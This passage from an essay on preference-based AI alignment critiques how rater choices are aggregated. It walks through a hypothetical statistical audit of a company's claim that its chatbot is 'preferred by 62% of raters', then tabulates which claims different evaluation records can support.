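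Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people can agree on a few norms more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes. They add that where people don't agree, designers could use the norms that people would hypothetically accept. The first point is persuasive for broad rules, such as a ban on threats, but the second gives a lot of discretion to whoever decides what people would accept.

A developer can still defend an aggregation rule if it states the rule openly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate the rule from the goal it serves. A company might give copyright holders a veto, or give extra weight to the people an answer could harm most, because they tend to know more about the harm. Ouyang and colleagues likewise suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. Stating the rule lets critics argue about the weights, which they can't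 do if they don't know that the training method has already set some.

The objection refutes the idea that raters' choices are themselves the goal of alignment. The choices are still useful as evidence, but a company that relies on them has to say what they are evidence of.

### An audit of "preferred by 62% of raters"

Suppose a company announces that its new chatbot is aligned with human preferences because it is "preferred by 62% of raters". For each of 2,000 prompts, a single rater saw an answer from the new chatbot and one from its predecessor, and had to choose the better one. The new chatbot won 1,240 times. These results don't support a prediction claim, which would require comparing a reward model's predictions with new votes.

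The auditor first asks who the raters were. Fifty freelancers judged 40 prompts each. If 31 of them always chose the new chatbot and 19 never did, then 62% of raters preferred it. But if each rater chose it for about 25 of the 40 prompts, 62% is the share of comparisons it won, not the share of raters who preferred it. Having only 50 raters also makes the estimate less precise. The standard error would be 1.1 percentage points with 2,000 independent votes, but 2.4 if votes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1.

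Suppose 40 of the 50 raters were under 40 and chose the new chatbot 70% of the time, while the ten older raters chose it 30% of the time. The average is 62%, but if the company's users are split equally between the two age groups, the figure for users would be 50%. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on only ten older raters, so the company should recruit more of them before making a claim about all its users.

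Raters had to choose the more helpful answer, and their guideline did not mention length. The new chatbot's answer was longer in 1,400 pairs, and raters preferred it in 68% of them. In the other 600 pairs, they preferred it in 48%. The longer answers may have contained more useful information, so raters weren't necessarily rewarding length itself. Relabelling the same pairs under a guideline that covers length would help show whether the new chatbot's lead depended on this omission.

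Next, the auditor asks whether the company kept individual votes. Here it did, with an anonymous number for each rater, so the auditor can check for the patterns above. Suppose instead that three raters had judged each pair and the company had kept only the majority's choice. If the new chatbot won 62% of these majority votes, its share of the individual votes could be anywhere from 41% to 75%. It would be 41% if the chatbot won all its pairs by two votes to one and lost all the others by three to none.

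How the company sampled answers can matter just as much. Suppose it generated two drafts with the new chatbot and showed raters the better one, but generated only one with the old chatbot. If the company could pick the draft that raters would like more, the new chatbot would win 67% of comparisons even if the two chatbots were identical.

The overall win rate can also hide differences between types of prompt. Suppose 1,800 prompts were everyday requests, of which the new chatbot won 68%, and 200 were medical questions, of which it won 8%. The total is again 1,240 wins, although raters strongly preferred the old chatbot's medical answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that feedback has to generalise from the answers, prompts and raters in the data to new ones, and the overall win rate does not show whether it does.

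Finally, the auditor asks which tests of disagreement the company ran. It ran none, so it can't tell preferences from guesses. It could repeat the study and let raters abstain. If they abstained on 20% of the pairs, and their earlier votes on those pairs had been coin flips, the new chatbot would now get 52% of the responses and the old one 28%, so the new one would get 65% of the responses that state a preference. The company could also have raters judge by the guideline and then by their own preferences. If the new chatbot won 62% of the time by the guideline and 51% by their own preferences, it would follow the guideline better than the old one, but raters would have almost no preference for it overall.

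What the company can claim depends on its answers.

| Records | Claim that they support |
|---|---|
| Fifty freelancers, one forced choice per pair, comparable answers, no tests of disagreement | These raters chose the new chatbot over its predecessor in 62% of comparisons on these prompts |
| A representative sample of users, votes linked to raters, an option to abstain, results by group and type of prompt | The new chatbot is this population's choice between the two, under a voting rule that the company names |
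| A guideline that raters read alike, with a separate question about what it requires | The new chatbot's answers follow the guideline better than its predecessor's |
| Only majority labels, an unpublished guideline, answers picked by the company | Nothing that an outsider can check |

Even the third claim is only relative, since both chatbots might often break the guideline. To show that the new one follows it, the company would have to check each answer separately and report how many pass. None of the records would show whether either chatbot gave an answer people would endorse on reflection, because raters could choose only between the answers they saw.

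Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their technique could align a model with a specific group of people for a specific application. They listed who had influenced the result (about 40 contractors, the researchers who instructed them, and the customers who supplied the prompts) but did not claim that these were the right people to ask.
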